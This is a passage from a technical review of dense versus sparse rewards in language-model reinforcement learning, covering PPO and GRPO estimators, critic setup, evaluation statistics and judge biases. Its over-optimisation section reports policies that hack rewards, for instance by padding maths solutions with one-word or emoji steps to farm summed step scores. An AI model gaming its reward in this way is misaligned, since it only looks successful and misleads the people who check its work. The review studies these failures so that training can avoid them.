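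Experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues supported this. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell as they lowered λ. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off did no harm. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue, a plain policy gradient that kept a learned critic but used λ = 1 and no clipping had a win rate about 20 percentage points higher than PPO's. They recommended treating the whole response as one action, as RLOO does. Instead of using a critic's forecast, RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the average of the others by subtracting that average.

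That gain came from changing the estimator, with the reward still at the end, and it is as large as many of the gains that dense-reward studies report. It does not prove that λ causes the dense-reward gains, because a weak PPO baseline would also widen the gap in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison. But the RED study used λ = 0.95 in every run. Chan and colleagues don't state λ, though their other settings match TRL's defaults, and TRL's default λ was 0.95. Neither study tested λ = 1 with PPO.

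RED's tests with RLOO are an indirect check, since RLOO gives every token the full score. RED shifts the total reward by the same amount for every response to a prompt, and RLOO removes that shift when it subtracts the average reward of the other responses. If RLOO used only each response's total reward, RED would therefore change nothing. Any real effect would have to come from crediting each token only with the rewards that follow it.

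| Average reward, LLaMA-7B | RLOO | RLOO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar, training prompts | 1.264 | 0.298 |
| Nectar, test prompts | −0.079 | 0.253 |
| TL;DR, training prompts | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| TL;DR, test prompts | 0.202 | 0.205 |

Under RLOO, RED had no visible effect on summaries, and on Nectar its effect changed sign between training and test prompts. GPT-4 preferred RLOO with RED on Nectar by 52.0% to 31.5% and was split on TL;DR, at 50.0% to 48.0%. These results are roughly what we would expect if much of RED's benefit under PPO came from compensating for the critic and for fading. The comparisons may also be noisy, since the gap of nearly 1 point on Nectar's training prompts is almost as large as RED's lead over PPO there.

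Not all the evidence favours λ as the explanation. In the macro-action study by Chai and colleagues, RLOO scored about the same as plain PPO on summaries, even though RLOO gave early tokens the whole reward.

### Separate values of λ for the policy and the critic

λ also affects what the critic learns. Implementations commonly train the critic toward $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, the advantage plus the old forecast. At λ = 1 this target equals the sum of the rewards that followed. At λ = 0.95 it is mostly a blend of the critic's own later forecasts, and 100 tokens before the end the final score contributes only 0.6% of it directly. News of the score then has to travel back through the critic's forecasts over many updates. A dense reward shortens the trip by placing reward near the early tokens, but raising the critic's λ does so without changing the reward.

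*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) proposes separate λ values for the critic and the policy in long chains of reasoning, where plain PPO failed badly. Its method, VC-PPO, uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from the actual outcome, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce their noise.

*VAPO* (2025) builds on that method and also adapts the policy's λ to the length $l$ of each response:

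$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

The study set λ according to response length, using 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one, so that the final reward affects advantage estimates over a similar fraction of each. The reward is a pass-or-fail check of the final answer. The study trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and removed one component at a time, measuring accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems.

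| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate λ values | 33% |
| Without length-adapted λ | 45% |

VAPO includes other changes, such as an added imitation loss on correct answers, so its 55-point improvement over plain PPO can't be attributed to the critic and λ alone. The ablations that remove one component at a time are more informative. Removing the separate λ values lowered the score by 27 points, even though both versions gave the reward at the end of the response. Sparse reward therefore didn't prevent strong learning once the estimator suited the response length.

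These responses run to thousands of tokens, whereas a TL;DR summary has a few dozen, so fading should matter far less for summaries, and the exact figures can't be applied to them. But the results do show that when PPO learns poorly from an end-of-sequence reward, the cause may be λ = 0.95 and an untrained critic more than the reward itself.

### Where the critic starts

Earlier RLHF recipes, including the one Huang and colleagues reproduced, initialized the critic from the reward model because a network trained to score finished answers should learn quickly to predict those scores. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* identifies this choice as a cause of the collapse. A reward model tends to score unfinished text too low, so the critic's predictions rise as the response nears completion, whatever the text contains. Early tokens therefore receive positive advantages, and the policy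 drifts toward shorter responses and loses the long reasoning it needs.

VC-PPO's remedy is to pretrain the critic. It samples responses from the starting policy and trains the critic on their final scores, with λ = 1, before updating the policy. Removing this step from VAPO lowered accuracy from 60% to 11%, the largest drop in the table.

The dense-reward studies initialize their critics in three different ways. The segment runs start the critic from the same language model as the policy. Li and colleagues don't say how they initialized theirs, but they used the code released for *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 study of helpfulness and harmlessness training, and that code copies the critic from the reward model by default. Chan and colleagues used TRL's PPO trainer, which adds a new output layer to the policy, so the critic's first predictions carry no information about the score.

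If Li and colleagues kept the default, their sparse run started with the prefix scores in its critic. Because shaping and critic initialisation are equivalent, its first advantages would have been roughly the same as those of RED with a zero critic. The RED run would have counted the prefix scores twice, once in the reward and once in the critic. In that case, RED's initial critic can't explain its lead, because it was the more distorted of the two. The lead would have to come from later in training, for example from the prefix scores staying fixed in RED's reward while training overwrites the copy in the sparse run's critic.

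In the ABC study, the sparse run had no such information at the start, so any sensible dense reward had more room to help. The shared network may also have mattered, because in TRL, errors in the critic's forecasts produce gradients that also change the policy's weights. With a score of 8 and forecasts of zero, the critic's mean squared error is 64 under a sparse reward and about 21 under equal shares. Chan and colleagues weighted the critic's loss at 0.1 in both cases and did not limit the gradient's size, so the sparse run's larger critic errors could have disturbed its policy more.

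Interference between the policy and a critic that shares its network could explain why sparse runs on long film reviews often reached a good policy and then lost it. Running the same test with a separate critic network would show whether interference was the cause.

The ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's also differs widely between the studies. It was 0.5 in RED's main tests ($5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic and $10^{-5}$ for the policy) and 18 in the segment study ($9 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$). If dense rewards help by making up for a poor critic, they should look better when the critic learns slowly, but neither study varied the ratio.

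### A more accurate critic with the same sparse reward

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the critic's accuracy in *VinePPO*. They trained models on maths problems with a reward for the final answer only. At points within a solution, they estimated the chance of success by sampling many completions and counting how many were correct, then compared that estimate with the critic's prediction. The critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps.

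VinePPO replaces the critic with estimates from sampling. For each reasoning step, it samples several completions from the text before the step and several from the text after it. If 3 of the 9 completions from before the step succeed and 6 of the 9 from after it succeed, the step's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9, or 0.33. VinePPO outperformed PPO on both maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, and matched PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer gradient updates. Each update needs much more sampling, so that figure does not measure savings in compute.

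VinePPO's advantage and RED's reward both measure the change in an estimate of the final score as text is added. VinePPO's advantage could be called a dense reward or a better critic, and the update would be the same. But RED gets its estimate from a frozen reward model trained only on finished responses, while VinePPO gets its estimate from the final scores of continuations sampled from the current policy. VinePPO's success shows that better information about each step can speed up learning. This supports the motivation for dense rewards, but PPO can get that information while keeping the original reward at the end of the response.

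A better critic or λ = 1 could therefore recover the part of a dense-reward gain that comes from the score reaching early tokens sooner. With λ = 1, the critic acts only as a baseline and can't supply information about which tokens helped, though an accurate critic with a lower λ can. A dense reward may still help if the reward model contains more information about individual tokens than the critic can learn during training.

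### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, an experiment has to cross the reward with the other settings that could explain the gains. A reasonable design has three rewards (end-of-sequence, equal shares and prefix differences), two values of λ (0.95 and 1) and three starting points for the critic (a new output layer, a copy of the reward model, and a critic pretrained on final scores), which makes 18 combinations. Each combination needs its own search over β and the learning rates, several seeds, and a comparison at equal KL, scored by an independent judge.

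The explanations predict different results. If fading causes the gain, equal shares should beat the sparse reward at λ = 0.95 but not at λ = 1. If the critic's initialization causes the gain, it should disappear once the critic is pretrained. If the reward model's information about tokens matters, prefix differences should still beat both equal shares and the sparse reward at λ = 0.95 with a pretrained critic.

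None of these groups has run this experiment, and the compute it needs is a fair reason. RED's reinforcement-learning stage on Nectar took about 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so running all 18 combinations with five seeds each would take some 8,600 GPU-hours, excluding tuning. The GPT-2 film-review task would need far less compute, and Chan and colleagues already ran each method ten times on it.

### Controls in four studies

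Yin and colleagues say that they tuned their baselines enough to ensure a fair comparison, but they don't list the values they tried.

| Setting | Chan and colleagues (ABC) | Li and colleagues (RED) | Yin and colleagues (segments) | Chen and colleagues (S2T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | Adaptive from 0.2, target 6 | 0.02; 0.1 for safety | 0.01 | Not in main text |
| Compared with sparse reward at equal KL | Yes, on training reward | No | KL not reported | No |
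| λ | Not reported; library default 0.95 | 0.95 | Not reported | Not in main text |
| γ | 1 | 1 | Not reported | Not in main text |
| Critic starts from | Not reported; library default is a new layer on the policy | Not reported; code default is the reward model | Same model as the policy | Not in main text |
| Reward normalisation | Off | Not reported | On; depends on position for segments | Not in main text |
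| Baseline tuning | No extensive search | Same PPO settings; no separate search reported | Tuned; details not reported | Same training budget |
| Seeds | 10 for film reviews; otherwise not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 3 for stability measures |

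## How far reward scores and win rates can be trusted

Better-controlled training runs won't settle whether dense rewards help unless the measure of success is reliable, and common measures can disagree sharply. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with plain PPO on the Nectar chat prompts. According to the reward model used in training, the PPO model beat the starting model on 91% of test prompts. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers, the PPO model won 33.5% of the comparisons and lost 31.5%.

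### What each measure can detect

The average reward during training shows whether PPO is raising the score it is trained to maximize. Scoring responses to new prompts with the same reward model also checks that the policy hasn't just adapted to its training prompts, but the reward model's errors carry over. A different reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, may not share those errors. Human ratings come closest to the goal of RLHF, but they are expensive and usually cover few prompts.

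| Study | Score from the reward model used in training | Other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (ABC) | During training | GPT-4, for dialogue |
| Li and colleagues (RED) | Training and test prompts | GPT-4; 20 people |
| Cao and colleagues (SCAR) | Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Yin and colleagues (segments) | Not reported | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues (S2T) | During training | GPT-4o-mini; a separate reward model |
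| Chai and colleagues (MA-PPO) | During training and final models | GPT-4; human annotators |

A judge's win rate can also suggest a larger improvement than the reward score does. On the TL;DR summaries, Li and colleagues' DPO version of LLaMA-7B had almost the same average reward as its starting model, yet GPT-4 preferred its summaries 64.5% of the time.

The people surveyed in the RED study favoured RED on all three datasets. On TL;DR, they chose RED's summaries 46.5% of the time and plain PPO's 36.5%. On the safety task, they chose RED 56.0% of the time and the PPO baseline 26.5%. Each dataset's questionnaire went to 20 people but had only ten questions. If most people agree about a given question, the 200 answers contain little more information than ten would, and the percentages are much less certain than they look.

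### Sampling error

For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Papers often compare two methods indirectly, by reporting each one's win rate against the same third model. Both win rates have sampling error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the interval for the difference is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval for either win rate alone.

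| Prompts | One win rate near 50% | Difference between two such win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (MA-PPO) | ±13.9 points | ±19.6 points |
| 200 (RED, inferred) | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |

The figure of 200 prompts for RED is inferred from the percentages that Li and colleagues published. A win rate of 33.5% is 67/200 in lowest terms, so if that percentage is exact, the number of prompts must be a multiple of 200. With 400 prompts, some percentages would almost certainly end in .25 or .75, and none do. The published rows also contain errors or gaps. ABC's wins, ties and losses with LLaMA-7B on Nectar add up to 90.5%, and one DPO row adds up to 100.5%.

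With 200 prompts, RED's 26-point lead in win rate over PPO for LLaMA-7B on Nectar has a confidence interval of about ±9 points, so sampling noise can't explain it. The 6.5-point lead for LLaMA3-8B has an interval of nearly ±10 and could be noise. On TL;DR, the 18-point improvement in wins minus losses for LLaMA-7B could also be noise, since its interval is about ±19. That interval is wider because wins minus losses varies more than a win rate.

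The segment method's length-controlled leads over the sequence reward are 4.0, 6.8 and 3.9 points, each with an interval of just over ±4. Only the interval for the 6.8-point lead clearly excludes zero. If we treat the three leads as independent, though, their average is 4.9 ± 2.4, which is stronger evidence of a difference between these particular trained models than any one comparison gives. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 test cases, the sequence, token and segment versions of Llama-3-8B scored 7.11, 7.13 and 7.15 out of 10, too close to rank.

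These intervals may be too wide, because both methods are usually tested on the same prompts against the same opponent. If some prompts are hard for both, the errors in their win rates partly cancel when the two are compared. Calculating how much narrower the intervals should be requires the result for each prompt, which papers seldom publish. Comparing the two methods' answers directly avoids this problem.

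More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose a model's win rate varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two runs of the same method would then differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty, even with unlimited prompts. With 805 prompts, the interval for a difference between two methods would widen from ±4.9 to ±9.6 points. The 3 points are an assumption, because most of the studies don't report how much their win rates vary across seeds. Chan and colleagues measured variation across ten film-review runs, but in reward rather than in a judge's preferences.

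### Length, formatting and other judge biases

AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length with a regression. For each model, it predicts the judge's choice on instruction $x$ from

$$P(\text{win}\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + c\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\Delta L$ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ measures the instruction's difficulty. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the fit. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

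The correction matters because policies easily learn to write longer answers. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier finding that PPO trained on response length alone can do about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. But the correction is only an estimate. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate and can't cleanly separate padding from useful detail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes verbosity bias as persisting despite such corrections.

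Judges also differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The length score below is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter. The formatting score is the share where the judge chose an answer in markdown (headings, bullets and similar formatting) minus the share where it chose plain prose with identical content.

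| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two small negative length scores could be noise, since there were so few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong preferences matter for SCAR because Cao and colleagues used that model as their judge. Reddit summaries leave little room for markdown, but differences in length could have affected the result.

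People also tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the model judges' preference for length may reflect real usefulness. In tests of spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a length preference of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. Soumik's study found a larger gap for formatting. On 30 pairs, two annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. AlpacaEval's length correction doesn't remove formatting bias, so a policy could raise its corrected win rate by adding bullets.

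Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, may be less of a problem with recent judges. Soumik measured a bias of at most 0.04, but the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as ties. Showing each pair in both orders is still a sensible precaution. The RED study used a prompt instructing GPT-4 to ignore the order, which is weaker protection.

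*UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrate their own answers to Arena-Hard questions and others underrate them. Comparing two policies trained from the same base model avoids the most direct form of this bias, because the judge wrote neither answer. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses evidence that judges also favour text they find predictable, so a policy could benefit if training moved its style closer to the judge's. This is a possible concern for RED, whose Nectar reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings.

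### Ties

Suppose method A wins 30% of its comparisons with the starting model, ties 60% and loses 10%. Method B wins 45%, ties 10% and loses 45%. B has the higher win rate, but it loses as often as it wins, while A wins three times as often as it loses. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 60% and B 50%. This is why RED's higher win rates for two base models on Nectar didn't come with clearly better margins.

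The number of ties also depends on the evaluation procedure. In the RED study, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a scale that coarse makes equal scores likely. Soumik counts a comparison as a tie if the judge changes its choice when the answers swap places, so an inconsistent judge produces more ties even if the answers differ in quality.

### Over-optimisation and learning speed

In their 2022 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton also traced how over-optimisation develops. They trained smaller reward models on choices made by the large one, which had 6 billion parameters and which they called the gold model, and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell while the training reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

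$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where α and β are fitted constants and β is not the KL weight. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The formula returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, so the policy loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. More comparisons and larger reward models generally led to better gold scores. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL.

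*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern beyond PPO, fitting the same formula to GPT-4 win rates for methods that train directly on preferences. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that token-level KL penalties in standard RLHF substantially reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward, but argues that they also restrict the policy too much. It proposes constraining the overall distribution of responses instead. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's tests, the KL penalty had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

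A dense reward with the same total as the sparse one can't change which responses the reward model overrates, but faster learning may bring the policy to those responses sooner. In an invented example with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 3.7 when KL is about 55. After 1,000 steps, a sparse run has reached a KL of 16 and a gold score of 3.2, while a dense run has reached a KL of 200 and a gold score of 2.5. If both runs follow the same curve, stopping the dense run near a KL of 55 would have given a better model than either.

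Neither the argument in Chen and colleagues' S2T study nor Chan and colleagues' limited check of ABC settles whether sparse or dense reward is riskier. Chen and colleagues argue that sparse reward is riskier because a few patterns with a large influence on the reward model can dominate the updates. But dense reward may credit those patterns even more directly.

In a coding environment, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that hacking began slightly later with partial credit for passing some tests than with all-or-nothing rewards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Partial credit makes the reward graded rather than dense, so this result doesn't settle whether dense rewards affect hacking.

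### Why policies can farm summed scores

When PPO maximises the sum of scores given to each unit of a response, a policy can raise its reward by adding units. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a maths solution. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on the sum of these step scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The policy learned to add short, useless steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One such response scored a total of 146, although a correct answer adds only 5 in the published settings.

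| Reward in PPO | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus summed step scores | 11.16% after one epoch |
| Correct answer plus standardised step scores | 29.66% after two epochs; 12.36% after five |
| Correct answer plus clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answer plus step differences | 30.68% |
| Correct answer plus clipping and differences | 31.44% |

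When step scores are summed, fifty empty steps that score 0.2 each add 10 to the total, twice the value of a correct answer. If a method instead divides one score for the whole response among its steps, adding steps raises the total only if the reward model scores the longer response higher. The reward model may still overrate length, and dividing the score equally or by attention can still bias PPO toward longer answers.

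Clipping removes the incentive to add steps by subtracting a threshold from every step score and setting any positive result to zero. An extra step then gets a reward of at most zero. The difference method gives step $k$ its own score minus the next step's score, $p_k - p_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for the final answer. Apart from the final-answer reward, the rewards from any earlier step $k$ onward sum to $p_k$, which is at most 1 however many steps follow.

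Unlike RED, which subtracts the previous prefix's score, Gao, Xu and colleagues subtract the next step's score from each step's score $p_k$. Over a whole solution, these differences add up to the first step's score alone. PPO still rewards good later steps, because the update for step $k$ excludes the $-p_k$ in the previous step's reward. The method therefore prevents reward farming but does not exactly preserve the original objective.

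Yin and colleagues also sum unit scores, so their segment rewards could in principle be exploited the same way. Their normaliser reduces the incentive to add segments, because a typical extra segment then earns about zero. Answers were longer without it. In one printed example, their segment reward model gave repeated sentences low scores, while their token reward model still scored some of the repeated words highly. This example shows how token rewards could lead to farming, but it can't establish how often that happens.

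Summing step scores also lets good steps make up for a wrong one, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. *Stop Summation* (2025) therefore scores a solution roughly by its worst step. Training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, whereas training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But at step 270 the process rewards rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply, so removing the benefit of extra solution steps delayed exploitation of the reward model but didn't prevent it.

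### What a credible comparison should report

For a claim that a dense reward produces a better model than a sparse one, a paper should report at least the following:

- Several training seeds for each method, with a judged result for every seed. Three is a bare minimum, and five would give a more useful estimate of the spread.
- Results from several checkpoints at matching KL divergences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that KL doesn't measure the amount of optimisation consistently across methods, so the paper should also compare checkpoints with matching training rewards.
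- Wins, ties and losses from a direct comparison of the two methods, with each pair shown in both orders. If a paper compares each method with a third model instead, it needs about 1,200 prompts to bring the interval for the difference down to ±4 points, unless it can use prompt-by-prompt results.
- The average length of each method's answers, with win rates before and after length correction. For open-ended chat, the amount of markdown matters too.
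- An evaluator that played no part in the training reward, including its preference data. If people provide the ratings, 200 prompts rated once each would give a better estimate of the average preference than ten prompts rated by 20 people.

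## Comparisons at equal compute in training with verifiable rewards

Most of the comparisons so far gave dense and sparse runs the same number of training steps, without accounting for any extra computation the dense reward needed. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest test of whether dense rewards justify their extra computation in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They trained small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on maths problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead of PPO, and a program checked each final answer, so there was no learned reward model.

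GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each problem, gives answer $g$ a reward $R_g$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and assigns every token of that answer the same advantage:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each token in those two gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

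In GRPO, the final score reaches early tokens undiminished, and there is no critic whose initial value estimates could be poor. Singh and colleagues also used no KL penalty. Several other explanations for dense-reward gains under PPO therefore don't apply here, so the test comes closer to measuring the value of credit assignment itself.

### Scoring a segment by finishing the answer many times

The study's main dense reward is a Monte-Carlo reward, estimated by repeated sampling. Singh and colleagues split each answer into six segments at five fixed token positions. From each position, the model writes $k$ new endings, and the share that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. A segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end, as in VinePPO. Singh and colleagues add this credit to $A_g$.

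Each update uses 64 answers, eight for each of eight problems, and with $k = 4$ these answers require 1,280 endings. The endings make up 91% of all tokens generated during training, and the method discards them after scoring.

Singh and colleagues therefore compared methods on two budgets, tokens and training time in GPU-hours. The token budget counts everything the model generates, including discarded endings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 12.25 million tokens, roughly what the $k = 4$ reward uses in 48 updates. Methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of training time, because a GPU generates endings quickly in large batches and the model is never trained on them. Generating 12.25 million tokens took 0.14 hours of training with the Monte-Carlo reward and 0.43 hours without it.

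The programme covered 1,668 runs on six models. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over eight attempts at each of 200 held-out problems. Runs with the same seed shared their training problems and the random draws used in evaluation, so each seed gave a paired difference that was less noisy than the difference between two independent runs. Singh and colleagues wrote down the hypotheses and main comparisons of each study before running it, but kept these plans in their own files, not in a public registry.

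### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the run with the $k = 4$ reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. At equal tokens it scored 14.3 points lower, because it had completed 50 updates and ordinary GRPO had completed 584. A second study repeated the comparison on twelve new seeds and also tried fewer endings per cut. The last three columns show the dense run's accuracy minus ordinary GRPO's, in percentage points.

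| Endings per cut | Updates within the token budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Singh and colleagues hadn't planned the equal-update and equal-time comparisons, but the dense run trailed at equal time in all twelve seeds for every value of $k$. Using fewer endings saved tokens and did little harm to the reward, since sampling noise contributed only about 4% of the mean squared size of the $k = 4$ update.

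The deficit also appeared on three Qwen3 models (8 to 10 points, with three seeds each) and on GSM8K (9.8 points). Its size on Qwen2.5-1.5B partly reflects a limit of 380 tokens per answer. At the start, 73% of answers reached the limit, so every run was partly learning to finish within it, and 50 updates left little opportunity for that. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points.

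The equal-time column compares runs early in training, when ordinary GRPO is still improving quickly. In another preregistered study, with 768-token answers and eight seeds, the dense runs trained for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use up its token budget. The $k = 4$ reward still trailed by 3.3 points. The $k = 1$ reward and a variant modelled on VinePPO, which takes four optimiser steps on each batch, each trailed by 1.1. The interval for $k = 1$ ran from −2.8 to +0.5, so this study doesn't rule out that one ending per cut does as well as ordinary GRPO in the same time. Training on the endings instead of discarding them did worst, at −5.2 points, because the larger updates took up 78% of the training time.

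A learned critic avoids the endings. Singh and colleagues fitted a linear predictor of success to the policy's internal states. When they credited each segment with the change in this prediction, accuracy was about the same at equal tokens (−0.4 points, interval −1.2 to +0.3). When they instead subtracted the prediction from the final reward as a baseline, accuracy was 0.7 points higher, but only at the last evaluation. Fitting the critic added nearly a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions trailed by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

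### Good gradients and a worse model

Checking whether a dense reward's update points toward higher accuracy takes less compute. Singh and colleagues estimated the direction of higher accuracy from separate samples. From both this direction and the reward's update, they removed anything that GRPO could have achieved by reweighting whole answers, leaving only what credit within an answer can add. The Monte-Carlo reward's update then had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the estimated direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the same rewards within each answer reduced the similarity to −0.01, so the placement of the rewards contained information. The RED study had no such shuffled control, although the control here tests gradients, not trained models.

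Good alignment did not make the model more accurate. In a separate experiment with a learning rate ten times as high, Singh and colleagues compared methods after equal numbers of updates and scored each model's single most likely answer. Adding the dense reward with a low weight kept accuracy within 3 points of ordinary GRPO, while a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. In the high-weight runs, the similarity stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs, which fits over-optimisation better than a reward that pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

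Another gradient test also took into account the noise in each update and the number of tokens it used. This test ranked the three Monte-Carlo rewards correctly. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, the predictions for five dense rewards were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high on average. An error of that size could mask most of the gains in the study or make similar gains appear where there were none.

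### What applies to methods that use a reward model

The token penalty doesn't apply to ABC or RED, which compute their reward shares from the pass the reward model already makes over the response. SCAR, the SHAP and LIME mixtures and S2T don't generate extra text either, but they rescore altered copies of each response, which would put them at a disadvantage in a comparison at equal training time, though not at equal tokens.

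The equal-update column is the relevant one for methods that assign credit with almost no extra compute. In that column, measuring credit by finishing the answers added between 1 and 2 points. This roughly indicates how much accurate credit placement can add when neither fading nor the critic affects the result. The figure comes from small models, maths problems and at most 163 updates, so it doesn't set an upper limit for RLHF. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that much larger gains under PPO come partly from correcting the advantage estimates.

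The same study shows how much a baseline's learning rate can matter. Singh and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the reward unchanged and trains on problems the model is likely to solve about half the time. The method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.7 points, but doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised it by 1.9. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the rate doubled throughout training lowered accuracy by about 3 points, whereas starting at the doubled rate and lowering it to zero brought ordinary GRPO to within half a point of the method. A dense-reward gain of a point or two could therefore disappear after a small search over the sparse baseline's learning rate, and the ABC and RED studies report no comparable search for their sparse runs.

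### Token rewards from a step scorer

Other work on reasoning reports much larger gains from dense credit. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a method called P2T (process-to-token) starts from a process reward model that someone else has already trained to score each step of a solution. It estimates how much the step's score $R_s$ would change if a padding token replaced token $i$. Calculating this directly would take one reading per token, so P2T approximates the change $I_i$ from the gradient of the score. The reward for a token in step $s$ is

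$$\tilde r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|},$$

with $\eta = 0.5$, and P2T adds it to the GRPO advantage.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.3% on AIME 2024 with P2T and 28.8% with GRPO, a difference of 11.5 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the average gain over seven benchmarks was 5.8 points. P2T beat GRPO in all 40 combinations of model setting and benchmark that the paper reports. Wu and colleagues also report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with P2T matched GRPO's best accuracy on AIME 2025 in a quarter to a third as many steps.

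Both methods had the same starting model, data and training settings, but P2T also had information from the step scorer. Each P2T step used more compute because it also ran the 7-billion-parameter scorer forwards and backwards, so the saving in steps does not show whether P2T also saved time.

In an ablation, giving every token its step's score raised the average across seven benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.6%, and the token weights raised it further to 53.8%. Both runs used the same scorer, so extra information can't explain the last 3.2 points.

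But the formula makes a 3.2-point gain surprising. The weights within a step add up to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the average token's reward changes by only 0.5%. A token with a fifth of the total influence gets only 10% more. The result also depended on the replacement token. With an end-of-turn marker instead of padding, accuracy was 50.3%, slightly below the run without token weights. Wu and colleagues report one figure per configuration and no variation across seeds, so the gain needs replication before it can count as strong evidence for token-level credit.

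### PRIME and Segment Policy Optimization

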